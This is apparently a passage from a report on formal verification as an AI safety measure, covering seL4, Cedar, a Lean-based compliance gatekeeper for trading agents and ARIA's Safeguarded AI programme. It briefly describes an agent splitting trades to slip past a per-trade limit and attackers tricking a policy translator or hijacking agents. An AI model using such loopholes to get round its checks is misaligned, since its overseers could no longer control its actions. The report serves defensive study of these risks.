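They reply that a developer can choose a conservative specification, which rules out some harmless actions in order to exclude all the harmful ones. They add that specifying the whole system can be easier than specifying one of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Similarly, the clinic avoids defining "medical information" by restricting every message from a conversation that has opened a record.

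Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to specify what the AI should do. That is true, but a vague specification weakens a proof more than it weakens a test. A verifier checks only what someone has written down, while a human tester who sees the assistant do something obviously wrong can report it even if no rule forbids it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

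A more sweeping objection is that mathematics makes such guarantees impossible. People who argue this often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a patient's record to an outsider. To see why, suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, sends a record to an outsider. The new program leaks a record if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

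The theorem leaves a lot of room for proof:

- Particular programs can still have proofs. A program with no means of sending anything can't send a record.
- A checker can be reliable if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. The Haskell type checker in ELBA works this way.
- The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A model that accepts and produces a limited amount of text on a finite computer escapes it in principle, though there are far too many inputs to try them all.
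- Engineers can choose a design that is easy to prove, such as the clinic's address rule.

The theorem does matter for agents that write and run their own programs. No checker can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so the harness must either refuse some harmless code or limit what any code can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues used a related argument from computability theory to claim that containing a superintelligent AI is impossible. Popular accounts presented this as proof that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, observes that this reading would also be a reason to give up on formal verification, a well-established field.

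### What it took to verify seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual benchmark for successful verification. A kernel controls the computer's memory and processor and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code always behaves according to its specification. This rules out classes of bugs, including the memory errors that attackers often exploit. Testing and use had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

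The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. If effort grew in proportion to size, verifying a 50,000-line harness would take about 115 person-years, while verifying a separate 500-line monitor would take just over one. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the part that enforces security small. AI can also reduce the work, as it did for Dongol's proofs about PlanTERS.

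The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors. The team also proved that seL4 can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data, but this proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. Assumptions about hardware can fail in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

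The clinic could run its records agent and mail agent as separate programs on seL4. The kernel would restrict them to permitted channels but would not check the content of their messages. If the clinic permitted the shared notebook, a diagnosis could still pass through it.

### Cedar and a proposal for banks

Developers have already largely verified policy engines, which are one part of agent systems. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a language for rules about who may do what. For example, the clinic could use a rule to let the assistant send a record if the recipient's address matches the patient's registered one. Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits.

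AWS engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides any rule permitting it. Customers use a separate implementation written in Rust. To check that it matches the model, the engineers run both on huge numbers of randomly generated cases and compare the answers. They reported finding four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 through random testing. As with ELBA, the proofs are about the model, and the evidence that the product matches it comes from tests.

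*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system for financial companies. Compliance officers would write policies in English, and Aristotle, an AI system that specialises in mathematical proof, would translate them into Lean. Whenever a trading agent proposed an action, software would generate a mathematical statement that the action complies with the policies. The action would go ahead only if Lean accepted a proof of that statement.

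The paper describes a design and a plan for introducing it, and links to code and a demo, but reports no experiments. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, which measured how long the Lean model takes to decide an access request. Proving that a trade complies with several financial rules is a different task and could take much longer. The claim that the design satisfies US securities rules is based on the paper's own interpretation of those rules.

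Rashie identifies the translation from English as the main weakness. The paper's example policy forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the Lean version applies this limit to each trade separately, an agent could commit 90% of the day's capital in ten trades of 9%. Lean would correctly accept all ten proofs because each trade meets the limit as translated, although the compliance officer meant the total. An attacker might also trick the translator into treating a forbidden action as permitted.

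To reduce these risks, the paper suggests a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a sandbox to contain a malicious proof. The sandbox would not stop a bad trade that Lean had approved, since an approved trade has to leave the sandbox to reach the market. The first phase of the plan would compare Lean's decisions with human reviews to measure how often the translations are wrong. The paper does not yet include this error rate, which is the most important number for the design.

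### ARIA changes course

The largest test of the Guaranteed Safe AI idea is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British government programme that Dalrymple set up. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs as a verifier does.

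The programme has since changed a great deal. In November, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for it. Dalrymple had thought that no applicant was likely to succeed, and that ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the same abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

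ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects in physical settings and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware, from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's emphasis has thus moved from proving that an AI's actions are safe to using AI to prove that other software is secure.

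ARIA's published results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. This work is useful, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a working AI system. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

Ammann's thesis also addresses two problems that critics had raised. First, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools to help people audit them. Second, someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system they are using. A patient who emails the clinic can't see which software is running there, so a published proof would not reassure her unless someone she trusted had checked the installation.

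In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but says it can't replace work on AI safety. Verified software and AI safety overlap more for agents than for chatbots, because a hijacked agent does much of its damage through weaknesses in other software. Proofs may still not be the most urgent need. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

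Two other public programmes address different parts of the problem. ARIA's Scaling Trust funds research on how agents belonging to different people can verify one another and negotiate securely, which would matter once the clinic's assistant deals with a supplier's agent. The US defence research agency DARPA runs AI Quantified, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and under which conditions. Such guarantees could help a developer work out how far a good test result applies to other tasks.
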